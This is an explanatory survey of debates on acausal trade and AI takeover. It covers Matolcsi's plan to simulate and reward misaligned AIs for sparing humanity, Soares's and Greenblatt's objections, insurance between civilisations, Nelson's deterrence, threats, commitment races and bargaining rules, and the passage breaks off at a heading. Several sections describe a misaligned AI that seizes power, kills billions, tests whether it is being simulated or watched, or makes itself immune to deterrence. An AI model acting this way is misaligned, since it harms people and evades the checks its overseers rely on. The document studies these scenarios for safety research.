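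Even if cosmic norms exist, they may not favour humanity. Bostrom warns against insisting that human norms prevail at all costs, and he doesn't claim to know what the cosmic host would want. An AI could follow cosmic norms very well and still leave people with nothing if those norms gave no special protection to the species that builds a superintelligence.

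## Would an AI that took over spare humanity for the sake of worlds in which it lost?

Nobody knows whether a cosmic host would care about people. A humanity that had kept control of its own AI presumably would, and Nesov argued that it could help people in worlds where humanity lost control. Matolcsi turned that argument into a detailed plan, with an offer to the AI, the terms of the trade, and a list of ways the plan could fail. Soares disputed it at length in the comments. He eventually withdrew one of his main objections but still expects the AI to kill us.

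### The offer

Suppose humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. Under the plan, humanity then spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build a superintelligence. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does next.

To earn a reward, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite itself so that it will never harm the people on Earth and will let them live freely for at least a billion years. It may interfere only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out with new technology.

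The AI has to spare humanity while it still can't tell whether its world is real. If it first makes itself much smarter, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, it gets no reward.

When an AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets to use as it likes, so long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it fails, they stop it but perhaps let it keep running on a server. Matolcsi wants even the AIs that fail to be glad they exist, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer isn't a threat.

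Suppose humanity fails, and a misaligned AI takes over the real world. It can't rule out that it is one of the simulated AIs, so it does as they would and rewrites itself to be unable to harm people. It then sets out to conquer the universe. The further it gets, the more confident it becomes that nobody is simulating it, but it still can't harm people.

An AI locked in a box could promise people half the universe in a deal for its release, then keep everything once it was free. This plan avoids that problem because the AI performs its side first, by changing its own goals. That may be hard to do reliably, since the AI would have to solve a version of the alignment problem for itself, but it would need to solve it anyway before building smarter successors.

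Soares had also argued that people couldn't tell an AI what they wanted precisely enough to make a bargain worthwhile. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to guess what would earn the reward, much as it did throughout its training, and doesn't need a definition of the good. He considers "leave them alone" a fairly easy guess. To make guessing easier, he published the rewards he would offer. He would give the full 10 planets if nobody died, and less in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would give 2 planets if it left just some people permanently alive and free, or if it killed everyone but kept their minds running in a virtual world. Improving the Earth in ways he and its inhabitants accepted could earn it another 10.

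Matolcsi hoped to get much more from an AI that cared only about its own survival. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an aligned successor that promised to protect it. They would let it survive with a probability of 50 per cent if it kept power but left people alone, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them. Such an AI might think it is equally likely to be simulated or real, and that it would be safe in the real world whatever it did. Its chance of survival would then be 100 per cent if it handed over power, 75 per cent if it only spared people, and at most 62.5 per cent if it harmed them. But anyone else who could run simulations could make the same AI their own offer, and Matolcsi came to think this part of the plan less likely to work.

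### What would it cost?

Let *q* be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation. Sparing the Earth gains it 10 real planets if it is in a simulation and loses it one if it isn't. An AI with a linear goal should therefore spare the Earth when 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent).

It looks as though humanity could make this very cheap by running a huge number of simulations and paying very little in each. To see why it can't, compare the two kinds of world directly. Let humanity's success have weight *p* and the AI's takeover have weight 1 − *p*, and let humanity pay *N* planets in total. The AI gains *pN* and loses 1 − *p*, so it holds back when

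*N* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If *p* is 0.2, humanity has to pay more than 4 planets for each planet the AI spares.

The number of simulations doesn't appear in that formula, but the two calculations agree. Suppose humanity runs *k* simulations and pays *b* planets in each. An AI that gives equal weight to every copy of its situation within a world should estimate

*q* = *pk*/(*pk* + 1 − *p*).

It holds back when *qb* is greater than 1 − *q*. Substituting for *q* turns this into *pkb* > 1 − *p*, and since *kb* is just the total payment *N*, the condition is the same as before. With *p* at 0.2:

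| Simulations | Planets paid in each | Total paid | Chance the AI is in a simulation | Does it spare the Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20% | yes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 71% | yes |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 71% | no |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 99.6% | no |

In the last row, the AI is almost certain that it is in a simulation, but it takes the Earth anyway because the reward is so small. If the AI's goal is linear, extra simulations help only by increasing the total reward. Soares and several other readers made this point, and Matolcsi largely accepts it. He says there is no trick, despite the word "bamboozle" in his title, and that people in luckier worlds are giving up resources to save people in unluckier ones.

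He would still run many simulations, because an AI that has just taken over might not be an ideal reasoner. It might dismiss a reward in another world but take seriously a 99 per cent chance that somebody is watching it. An AI that follows causal decision theory would respond only to the simulations. Dividing the same total among a million simulations takes few extra resources, so humanity might as well do it.

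### How common are the worlds where people win?

In one scheme that Soares had criticized earlier, the AI gives people half of the reachable universe, and they later use part of it to simulate the AI and reward it. If they give back 1 per cent of the universe, the AI ends up with 51 per cent, when it could have kept all of it. The AI can't come out ahead if its reward is taken from what it gave up. Matolcsi agrees, and in his scheme the reward comes from worlds where people won without any help from the AI.

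Soares doubts that there are enough worlds in which the AI lost. Someone can give humanity a 20 per cent chance of winning without believing that it wins in 20 per cent of quantum branches. Suppose alignment is either so easy that nearly every civilisation like ours manages it, or so hard that almost none does, and we think each equally likely. Our chance is then about 50 per cent. But if an AI has taken over, alignment was almost certainly hard, and hardly any branches contain survivors who could give the AI something in return for sparing us.

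He imagines that humanity would have survived only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had gone its way. The survivors then have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, so they would have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets in exchange for one. If the 20 billion galaxies within reach have 100 billion stars each, that is about 19 planets from every star system, more than twice the eight in ours.

Sparing the Earth may also slow the AI down, and a year's delay loses it about one part in 5 billion of everything within reach. The survivors would have to cover that too:

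| Weight of humanity's success (*p*) | Price of one planet | Price of a year's delay, as a share of all humanity holds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 in 5 billion |
| 20% | 4 planets | 1 in 1.25 billion |
| 1% | 99 planets | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 in a million | a million planets | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in a billion | a billion planets | a fifth |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 4 × 10²² planets | far more than all of it |

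Matolcsi allows that delay might lose the AI fifty times as much, because expanding aliens might take whatever it was too slow to reach. At that rate, a humanity whose success had a weight of one in a million would have to give the AI 1 per cent of everything for each year of delay. So the plan works over a very wide range of odds, but not if success is extremely unlikely.

His main reply is that *p* should be how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, rather than our own chance of success from today. Those civilisations could have separated from ours 200 years ago. They only need to resemble us enough that his writing the proposal is evidence that someone there had the same idea. A civilisation that was unsure of its own chances before it succeeded would have an obvious motive to act on that idea.

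Soares accepts that humanity is more likely to survive in branches that separated from ours earlier. He thinks 75 lucky events fifty years ago would very likely have been enough for humanity to survive, because chance affects who is born. But the earlier the branches separated, the less the survivors have to do with us. People in branches that separated at the last minute remember us, but nearly all of them are dead. There are more survivors in branches that separated long ago, but they have many other doomed populations to think about.

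This last worry seems partly mistaken. If there are more doomed populations, there are also more survivors to contribute resources to saving them, and how much each survivor must give depends only on the ratio of doomed populations to survivors. The worry holds only if distant survivors would rather help someone closer to themselves.

Greenblatt and Matolcsi also argued that Soares couldn't consistently believe humanity's chances were as low as 2⁻⁷⁵, even across branches that separated recently, and still work to prevent a takeover. Suppose his whole career lowers the chance of a takeover by only one in 10 billion. If a quantum event keeps him from catching a cold, the extra week of work lowers it by about one in 10 trillion, which is billions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. If his work can't make even that much difference, they said, he would do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares answered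 that people can be unsure which way an outcome is determined and still have good reason to work on it. He added that 2⁻⁷⁵ was roughly the point at which the survivors would have too little to trade for a star, and had never been his estimate of humanity's chances.

Greenblatt's calculation makes the most extreme odds hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the survivors could give the AI enough in return for sparing humanity. A chance of one in 10 billion is far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵, but at those odds the AI would still lose twice as much from a single year's delay as humanity had to offer.

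The dispute depends a great deal on when the AI decides. In the example where alignment is either easy or hard, an AI that has worked out that alignment was hard will want 4 × 10²² planets. An updateless AI that used the odds from before anyone knew would settle for slightly more than one planet. As in counterfactual mugging, it would then be trading with a humanity that, as things turned out, had almost no chance of existing.

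Matolcsi tries to get a similar result from AIs that aren't updateless by requiring them to bind themselves early. He also suggests simulating civilisations even more careless than our own, so that an AI surrounded by incompetent people can't conclude that its world is real. Some simulations could have a much smaller universe, which would give the AI reason to suspect that the universe outside was larger and its owners richer. The simulators might also tamper with an AI's reasoning to make it underestimate humanity's chances, so that a real AI couldn't trust its own calculation that humanity had never had a chance. He isn't sure that this would be ethical.

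### Does the payment reach the right AI?

Misaligned AIs won't all want the same thing. Soares imagines that AIs make paperclips in 1 per cent of branches, giant gold obelisks in another 1 per cent, and so on through a very long list. The survivors don't know which AI killed people in other branches, so they don't know what to offer in trade.

The survivors can deal with this by choosing at random which AI's goal to serve. Suppose a fraction *f* of misaligned AIs want obelisks. Those AIs rule worlds with a combined weight of (1 − *p*)*f*, and each gives up one planet. If the survivors draw an AI in the right proportions, they fill *N* planets with obelisks with probability *f*, which is worth *pfN* to those AIs. The *f* cancels, so the survivors must offer the same number of planets as when every AI wanted paperclips. Simulations need no special effort to do this, because whichever AI appears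 in one gets planets to use for its own goal.

No single humanity has to simulate every goal an AI might have, which one reader calculated would take 2¹⁰⁰ simulations if specifying a goal takes 100 bits. Each obelisk AI has only a tiny chance of being rewarded, but it makes up an equally tiny share of the AIs that have to give something up.

Soares then objected that the survivors wouldn't know the right proportions. He compared their task to describing a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to make up a plausible-looking arrangement of the particles, but extremely hard to make up one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. In the same way, the survivors might simulate endless plausible civilisations that never arise in any real branch, so nearly all the resources they hand over would go to AIs that never had a planet to spare.

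On this argument, each bit of uncertainty in the survivors' guesses beyond what exists in reality doubles the amount they must offer the AI. With 50 excess bits, they must offer about 10¹⁵ times more, which they could still do for a single planet if *p* were 0.2, but not if it were one in a billion. Soares thought the excess could easily be 1,000 bits, in which case they could not offer enough for anything.

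Matolcsi replied that the AI is no better at this than the simulators. Suppose civilisations succeed in half of all branches, and each one that succeeds runs two simulations. A young AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, and who its makers were. It can't use such facts to judge whether it is in a simulation unless it knows which of them are more common in reality than in simulations.

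Matolcsi and Soares couldn't settle their disagreement in public, so Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet, with judges to decide who was right. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares conceded that the survivors don't have to make up civilisations, because they could watch real alien species in their own territory and wait until one of them was about to launch a misaligned AI. That AI would be physically real, and someone more powerful would still decide its reward.

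But Soares thinks the concession turns the plan back into the sale of people to aliens, with the same doubt about what the buyers would want. The survivors needn't hide from a real AI nearby. Instead of secretly waiting to see whether it leaves its makers one star, and then giving it two, they could show themselves, buy its makers for one star, and give the makers a second. Either way, the AI gains one star and its makers get one. Matolcsi still thinks humanity should run some simulations of invented civilisations, because these could protect people even from an AI that had found no aliens within reach.

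### Could the AI tell that its world is real?

Soares thinks the real world would differ from any simulation people could run before they have a superintelligence, both in having more computing power and in containing a full explanation of how the AI came to exist. To check whether it was in a simulation, the AI could factor enormous numbers, which would take more computing than its makers could have faked. It could also make brilliant trades on the stock market and see whether prices reacted as they would if millions of real people were involved.

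These tests work much less well against a civilisation that owns billions of galaxies. Its simulation only has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over one planet. The simulators could alter the AI's sensor readings or even its thoughts. They could also skip computers and let life evolve on a real planet under a fake sky. The AI can't know what physics is like outside any simulation it might be in, so it can't tell what would be too hard to simulate. The rules also forbid it to run the tests before it has bound itself.

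However, the simulators' ethics could allow an AI to work out that it isn't in a simulation. Matolcsi insists that everyone in the simulations should end up glad to have lived. Ideally the simulated people would be unconscious, or consenting actors from outside, and if they had to be real they would get some kind of afterlife. The simulated AI has to be conscious, because if simulators only ever created unconscious AIs, a conscious one would know that it wasn't in a simulation. An AI in constant misery could also conclude that it wasn't simulated, since no decent simulator would have made it, and it could then kill everyone without fear of losing the reward. Matolcsi sees no way around this but thinks such an AI is unlikely.

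### Would anyone pay, and would anyone outbid them?

Soares suspects that the survivors would have better uses for their planets. He guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two half the size, so he doubts that survivors would want to give up part of their own world for a small share of another. Matolcsi finds this baffling, because many people think it is obviously worth giving up a few distant planets to keep everyone on Earth from dying. Not everyone would have to take part. If the people now alive ended up with equal shares of the universe, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million. If *p* were one half, that is about what they would have to offer for a year's delay, by Matolcsi's more cautious figure. At a *p* of 0.2, it would take about 320 people.

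Several readers pointed out that no promise made today can force anyone to hand over planets in the distant future, and the AI would know this. A deal is still possible, but the survivors have to offer more. If the chance that they keep the promise is only *c*, the offer has to be more than (1 − *p*)/(*pc*) planets. With *p* at 0.2, 10 planets is enough as long as the AI thinks the survivors are more than 40 per cent likely to keep their word.

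The AI might also wonder why the simulators would want mercy. They could instead reward it for making corkscrews, or for pursuing its own goal with great skill. Matolcsi thinks that anybody who simulates this moment in history is probably descended from it. The simulators could be misaligned AIs or people, but people would have at least as much reason to simulate it, and they know they would want mercy from the AI. One reader asked whether the AI should also worry about the heirs of crows or whales, which might have evolved civilisations. Matolcsi answered that crows never feared that primates would win, and never promised to reward primates for mercy if the primates lost.

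Another reader pointed out that an AI could make a counter-offer by wiping out humanity, then simulating its younger self and rewarding it for going ahead. If it took over far more often than people succeeded, it could run far more of these simulations than they could. But a paperclip maximiser would gain nothing from this reward, because any planet it gave to a copy of itself would have become paperclips anyway. Humanity's offer adds paperclips in worlds that would otherwise have few. The counter-offer is a bigger problem for the plan if the AI cares about its own survival, since it might then prefer to simulate and protect as many copies of itself as possible. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about that case.

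A rival bidder would have to want something else from the AI that took over Earth, and want it about as much as people want to live. He expects such bidders to be rare, since few others already have anything on Earth to protect. That is plausible for Earth in particular, but nobody knows who all the bidders might be.

### Insurance between civilisations

The plan so far depends on some version of humanity winning. Greenblatt suggested that different species could insure one another. In his example, three planets each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI, and each species would give up a thousandth of its future wealth to avoid dying. If they agree that any survivors will pay the AIs on the other planets to spare the species that made them, a species dies only when all three lose control. Its chance of survival rises from 50 per cent to 87.5 per cent.

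Soares replied that the more capable species would soon work out that they were in little danger and would then have no reason to join, just as nobody would share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten. Likewise, all three species would want the deal before they knew which of them was competent, so an updateless species should honour it after finding out.

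Soares expects a successful civilisation to look back at the points where its own history could have gone wrong and to spend resources for the sake of those branches, but he doubts that it would choose to insure us. We would be asking it to decide without using its knowledge of how competent it is, which he compares to a contract that becomes void if you read the small print. It could spend the same resources on branches closer to its own. It could even recreate some of the dead itself instead of giving resources to the AI.

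Greenblatt thought Soares was treating humanity as certain to be the smoker. As Greenblatt understood him, Soares put the chance of a takeover at about 85 per cent, which leaves a 15 per cent chance that we are the ones who contribute to the pool. Greenblatt also argued that more than one in a thousand civilisations that look about as competent as ours should survive, even if alignment is very hard. If one in a thousand survives, each survivor spends a millionth of its resources on the pool, and distance, transaction costs and competing offers reduce what arrives by another factor of 1,000, people still get about a trillionth of their universe. That is far more than the Earth, though it would cover less than two days of delay.

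The example with three planets assumes that each species succeeds or fails at alignment independently. If alignment is beyond every species at our level, they all fail, and none is left to give the AIs anything in return for sparing the others. Soares thinks there is a decent chance of this, and it seems to be the most serious problem with the idea.

In May 2025 a contributor to LessWrong asked whether civilisations should therefore choose how to align their AIs at random. Suppose there are two methods, exactly one of them works, and the evidence slightly favours the same one everywhere. If every civilisation uses the favoured method, they all live or all die. If each tosses a coin, about half survive whichever method works, and the survivors can save the rest by trading about one planet for each. But each civilisation would have to accept a slightly lower chance of success in the hope that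 strangers were doing the same. Randomising also wouldn't help if neither method worked.

Greenblatt and Soares ended closer to agreement than they began. Greenblatt agreed that people are more likely to owe their survival to somebody's kindness than to insurance. If kindness wasn't already enough, he guessed that insurance was 35 per cent likely to matter on his own view of the risks and 20 per cent likely on Soares's. Another participant gave an insurance trade about a 30 per cent chance of saving a substantial part of humanity, assuming that nothing requiring fewer resources had already done so. None of them offered much basis for these numbers. Soares still thought that anything humanity's survival earned through insurance would be small next to what nearby aliens might offer for stored human minds.

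### What the deal wouldn't prevent

Even an AI that accepts the offer might kill billions of people while taking over. Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to the dead, so the AI would lose a little over one of its 10 planets for killing a billion people. But if it is in the real world, raising its chance of beating its rivals by one in a billion is worth about two trillion star systems. He writes that the AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but nothing in the plan would stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to taking over. He agrees with Christiano that a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions.

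This problem is worse because the AI has to make its largest sacrifices during and just after the takeover, when it is probably still poor at predicting what distant civilisations would do. It may not have thought about them at all.

Some AIs would have goals that no decent simulator could reward. Matolcsi thinks this is more likely than endless misery, because an AI trained on human data may well have strong preferences about what happens to people. He would try to negotiate with such an AI. If it cared most about hunting foxes, he might offer it 30 planets instead of 10 on condition that it hunted robot foxes that couldn't feel anything. But if it wanted to do something terrible to people, there might be no acceptable offer, and then it would gain nothing by sparing them.

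An AI might also ignore the argument. Plenty of people who are shrewd about power would laugh at the idea of giving up a planet to please simulators they had never seen. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude wouldn't manage to take over, but he admits that nobody knows how such a mind would work. His critics mostly assumed instead that the AI would reason about decision theory almost perfectly. In February 2026, people on LessWrong were still discussing whether AIs that seek reward would respond to distant incentives.

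Finally, some of the people who would give up planets have reason to refuse the deal. The AI accepts only if *pN* is greater than 1 − *p*, so humanity always gives up more planets than it saves, weighted by how likely each world is. If *p* is 0.2 and humanity offers 10 planets, it gives up 2 to save 0.8. Matolcsi admits that a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible wherever it is, should turn this down, since those planets could have held flourishing lives. He would make the deal anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

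For the same reason, he doesn't think the plan makes a takeover acceptable. At best, people would keep one planet and lose everything else they could have reached. They would also have less to bargain with in every other world, because what humanity can get by trading in worlds where it fails depends on how often it succeeds.

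## Could threats, early commitments or disagreement over terms defeat trade across worlds?

Matolcsi took care to offer the AI a deal rather than threaten it. The difference matters because many people who work on decision theory expect a superintelligence to accept good offers and ignore threats. Yudkowsky stated this as a policy in an early discussion of blackmail by AIs, though he admitted that he didn't yet know how to derive it.

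### Offers and threats

An offer and a threat can create the same incentive. The difference is that, compared with nobody trying to influence it, the other side is better off if it accepts an offer and worse off if it refuses to give in to a threat.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has 100 paperclips and humanity wants it to spare some people. Humanity could arrange for the AI to end up with 150 paperclips if it spares them and 100 if it doesn't, or with 100 if it spares them and 50 if it doesn't. Sparing them is worth 50 paperclips either way. Whether each policy is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline, which is what humanity would have done anyway:

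| What humanity would have done anyway | AI's paperclips in that case | 150 if it spares people, 100 if not | 100 if it spares people, 50 if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the AI 50 paperclips | 150 | threat | threat |
| Left it alone | 100 | offer | threat |
| Melted down 50 paperclips for scrap | 50 | offer | offer |

Dai thought the natural baseline was the outcome in which each side pursues its own goals without trying to influence the other, though he admitted he was relying mainly on intuition. Another participant saw no reason to treat inaction as special, since someone who could make 1,000 paperclips and offers to make 100 could also be said to be threatening not to make the other 900.

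An agent might also manipulate the baseline. Suppose an AI is torturing a billion beings and offers to stop in exchange for something it wants. This is blackmail if the AI started the torture to get a deal, but a genuine offer if it simply enjoys torture. Yudkowsky accepted this distinction but pointed out that the AI might have made itself enjoy torture a billion years earlier, just to have something to trade.

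Threats may also be more useful against an aligned AI than against a paperclip maximiser. Anyone with enough computers can create simulated people and threaten to hurt them, but making new paperclips and then melting them leaves the maximiser no worse off. Dai worried that an AI that cares about people would therefore bargain at a disadvantage.

### Nelson's attempt at deterrence

Nelson's 2007 proposal concerned a rogue AI that wants to calculate a number, C, to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computers to do it. He promised that, if people built a friendly AI instead, he would have it simulate this rogue AI. If the simulated AI tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it calculate C harmlessly. In a second version, he promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best,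 and then act as if he had made it.

The philosopher Adam Elga described something similar in 2004. His Dr Evil learns that someone has made a copy of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr Evil should surrender because he can't be sure that he isn't the copy. In the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson doubted that Elga himself would give in.

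Nelson also listed ways an AI might be impossible to deter. It might destroy the world before it had thought about simulations. Its makers might have built in the belief that its world is real. Or it might aim never to let anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals. He thought the plan would probably fail but was still worth trying.

In 2010 a LessWrong reader suggested that before looking at the outside world, the AI could protect itself by making itself unable to understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would then see that threatening it was useless.

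Another reader worked out when the AI would benefit from making itself unable to understand threats, if the simulators punished it anyway. Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of finishing C if it takes the Earth and a 90 per cent chance if it doesn't. Once it can't understand threats, it will take the Earth, so it will finish C 99 per cent of the time in the real world and never in a simulation. It should therefore alter itself only if it is more than about 91 per cent sure that its world is real (0.90 ÷ 0.99).

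Nelson answered that deterrence was bound to fail only if all AIs altered themselves to ignore threats from everyone, including agents they considered irrational, and every simulation meant to deter them counted as a threat. He asked what his critics meant by "threat".

His plan hardly threatens this AI. The AI wants C calculated, and nobody was going to calculate it in a world that people control. If people switch off the copy, the AI is no worse off than if they had never simulated it, and if they let the copy finish, it gains. The plan would threaten only an AI that cared about what happened to its copies, since people would be creating some of them just to make them suffer a loss.

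One reader said she would defy anyone who threatened to torture simulations of her. She reasoned that if she was real, the threat could not hurt her, and if she was a simulation, she would endure the torture so that the real version could win. Her reasoning works for somebody who cares only about the real world. But the rogue AI cares about getting C, and a calculation done inside a simulation is still a real one.

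Other readers, including one called norman noman, turned the plan into mutual cooperation. Rogue and friendly AIs would all simulate one another, and each would help the others in the worlds it controlled. None would gain by moving first. Nesov based his own version on counterfactual mugging and gave Nelson some of the credit. Nelson's older version still has followers. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* calls it "Rolf Nelson's attack" and argues that any AI reading the message is probably in a simulation that tests how it treats people.

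### Why refuse a threat?

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a simple case of blackmail. Omega, a nearly perfect predictor, knows something embarrassing about you and will publish it unless you pay $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so it threatens only people it expects to pay.

Suppose publication would be as bad for you as losing $1,000. Once Omega has made the threat, paying the $100 is better for you than refusing. But if Omega correctly predicts whether someone would pay 95 per cent of the time, people who pay face a threat 95 per cent of the time and lose $95 on average, while people who refuse face one only when Omega makes a mistake and lose the equivalent of $50 on average. Refusing is the better policy as long as Omega is right more than about 91 per cent of the time.

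Soares applies this reasoning to people who try to threaten a superintelligence. He imagines an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, which runs from 0 to 1. People promise that, in the few worlds where they survive, they will run enormous numbers of copies of the AI and give a reward of 0 to any copy that betrays them. Soares thinks an AI following logical decision theory would ignore the threat, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them.

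People might reply that they really would punish the copies, whether or not it worked. Soares doubts that many people could honestly say so, because they would have to be willing to spend their resources on punishment even after seeing that the AI definitely doesn't give in. Anyone who makes the threat because it might work doesn't meet this condition.

Soares's conclusion depends on what other agents the AI expects to meet. Some might be stubborn and carry out their threats even against agents that never give in. Others might be opportunists who threaten only agents they expect to give in. Soares expects opportunists to damage their own minds and hide the evidence if passing for stubborn would let them rob the AI.

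Suppose each threatener demands 10 star systems and will destroy 30 if the AI refuses. If the AI may meet 10 stubborn threateners and *n* opportunists, it loses 10(10 + *n*) star systems by giving in to all of them. It loses 300 by refusing, because opportunists leave alone an AI that would refuse. It should therefore refuse if there are more than 20 opportunists and give in if there are fewer. Soares's "pretty-strong guess" is that opportunists would be common enough to make refusing the better policy. Under the same decision theory, the AI should give in if it were in a universe where nearly all threateners were stubborn.

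One of his readers noted that an AI about to take over is, in a sense, threatening us. If so, it isn't clear why the AI, rather than us, should be the side that gets to refuse.

### The race to commit first

A policy of refusing to give in to threats prevents them only if the other side considers it before deciding whether to make one. Likewise, a policy of carrying out threats works only if the other side considers it before deciding whether to give in, so each side wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this race to commit could lead to disaster.

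His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw away their wheels at the same time, they crash.

Suppose two agents can divide 100 units. Each can commit to demanding 80 without first modelling the other, or wait and respond to whatever the other does:

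| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| **A commits** | A gets 80, B gets 20 | both get nothing |

If they choose independently and follow the same strategy, each commits 60 per cent of the time in equilibrium. Both then get nothing 36 per cent of the time, and each averages 32 units instead of the 50 it would get if both waited.

Agents in different worlds can race to commit first, because "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If an agent models its rival and finds it committed to a fixed demand, the agent does best to accept, but an agent that has already committed can model its rival without being influenced by what it finds. Becoming updateless is an extreme case of early commitment, since it amounts to making many commitments at once.

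Kokotajlo considers the objection that a superintelligence would see the danger. He replies that the race rewards committing before thinking, so an early and less wise version of the AI might make the commitment. Another objection is that people seldom ruin themselves in this way. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't make herself do it. An AI could bind itself by changing its code. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

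The Center on Long-Term Risk points out in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that the ability to make credible commitments would also let AIs cooperate. An AI could promise to cooperate if and only if the other has made the same promise, much like Tennenholtz's programs. But two AIs could also bind their successors to incompatible demands before handing over to them.

People could get into this kind of race with AIs that don't exist yet. Suppose they tell each AI in a box that it can have one star system or be shut down and replaced by a different design. If there are 1,000 equally likely designs and all would accept, each can expect a thousandth of a star system. If all would refuse anything less than half the universe, and people eventually give way, each can expect a thousandth of that half. A reader of Soares's argument suggested that all superintelligences would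 therefore refuse such small offers.

One proposed remedy is a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the others' commitments and withdraw its own. That might help AIs on the same planet, but agents in separate worlds have no shared clock and can't announce anything to each other. They would have to predict one another's first demands and any revisions.

Trade has better prospects if many agents don't give in to bullying, perhaps because evolution or culture has given them defences against it. Committing early to a greedy demand would then lead to damaging fights, and others might join forces against an agent known for making such commitments. Kokotajlo hopes that any AI able to kill everyone would also be able to avoid races to commit first, but he is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists, even in theory.

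### Choosing the same bargain without talking

Two agents that want to be fair can still end up fighting if they have different ideas of fairness. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

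The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions are both standard in economics. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Neither depends on the units in which each side measures its utility.

Suppose humanity and a paperclip maximiser can gain a total of 12 units by trading and can divide them as they like, except that humanity can't use more than 6. Nash's solution gives each side 6, because 6 × 6 is the largest possible product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, which here is two-thirds, so the maximiser gets 8 of its possible 12 and humanity gets 4 of its possible 6.

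If humanity insists on Nash's solution and the maximiser on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they demand 14 units between them and both get nothing. If they swap rules, they demand only 10, and both can have what they asked for. So the disagreement is dangerous mainly when each side insists on the rule that gives it more.

The rules can also produce nearly the same split. In the earlier trade between two equally likely worlds, where humanity's utility was the square root of its share, Nash's solution gives humanity 36.92 per cent of each world and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it 36.96 per cent. Two agents that had bound themselves too rigidly to different rules would, absurdly, lose the whole trade over this difference.

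If the two agents could talk, they might notice that their terms differ and split the difference. Rulers of separate worlds can't talk, so each has to decide how much to give by predicting the other's terms, while the other does the same. They need a rule that both would pick independently.

*Acausal trade naturally results in the Nash bargaining solution* argues that supply and demand would lead agents trading across worlds to Nash's solution. In its example, Alice wants apples and Bob wants oranges. Alice can produce 4 oranges by giving up 3 apples, and Bob can produce 4 apples by giving up 3 oranges, so each gains one piece of fruit by trading. If each thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the other exists, the 4 pieces are worth only 2 in expectation, less than the 3 given up, so the trade is no longer worthwhile. The comparison with a market is limited because real markets find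 prices through many actual trades, while each agent here would have to calculate the price alone.

Yudkowsky proposed a way for agents to cooperate without agreeing on what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, he suggests accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. Then nobody can profit by pretending to have a greedy idea of fairness.

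In his example, two players get 8 each if they fail to cooperate. You think the fair result is 12 each, while the other player thinks it is 11 for you and 13 for them. If you accepted that split, you would encourage others to adopt the same view of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for them, since you both do worse than under either player's idea of a fair deal.

A reader proposed a simpler method that gives each side what the other considers its fair share. In the dispute over 12 units, the maximiser would get 6 and humanity 4. Yudkowsky's method would give them slightly less, perhaps 5.5 and 3.5, to discourage harsh demands. Under the simpler method, a side loses nothing by making such demands, because its own idea of fairness affects only what the other side receives. Both methods require each agent to know what the other considers fair.

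Some rules for dividing the gains also reward agents for being dangerous. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses one, the CoCo value, which gives each side half of the total, plus or minus half of the lead that one could gain over the other in an open fight. Suppose two evenly matched agents are dividing 100 units, so each gets 50. One then invents a weapon. Using it would set the inventor back 10 units and the other agent 60. The inventor could therefore gain a lead of 50, so the split becomes 75 to 25 in its favor, even if it never uses the weapon. Agents under this rule have a reason to keep inventing more harmful weapons.

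### Bargains between more than two

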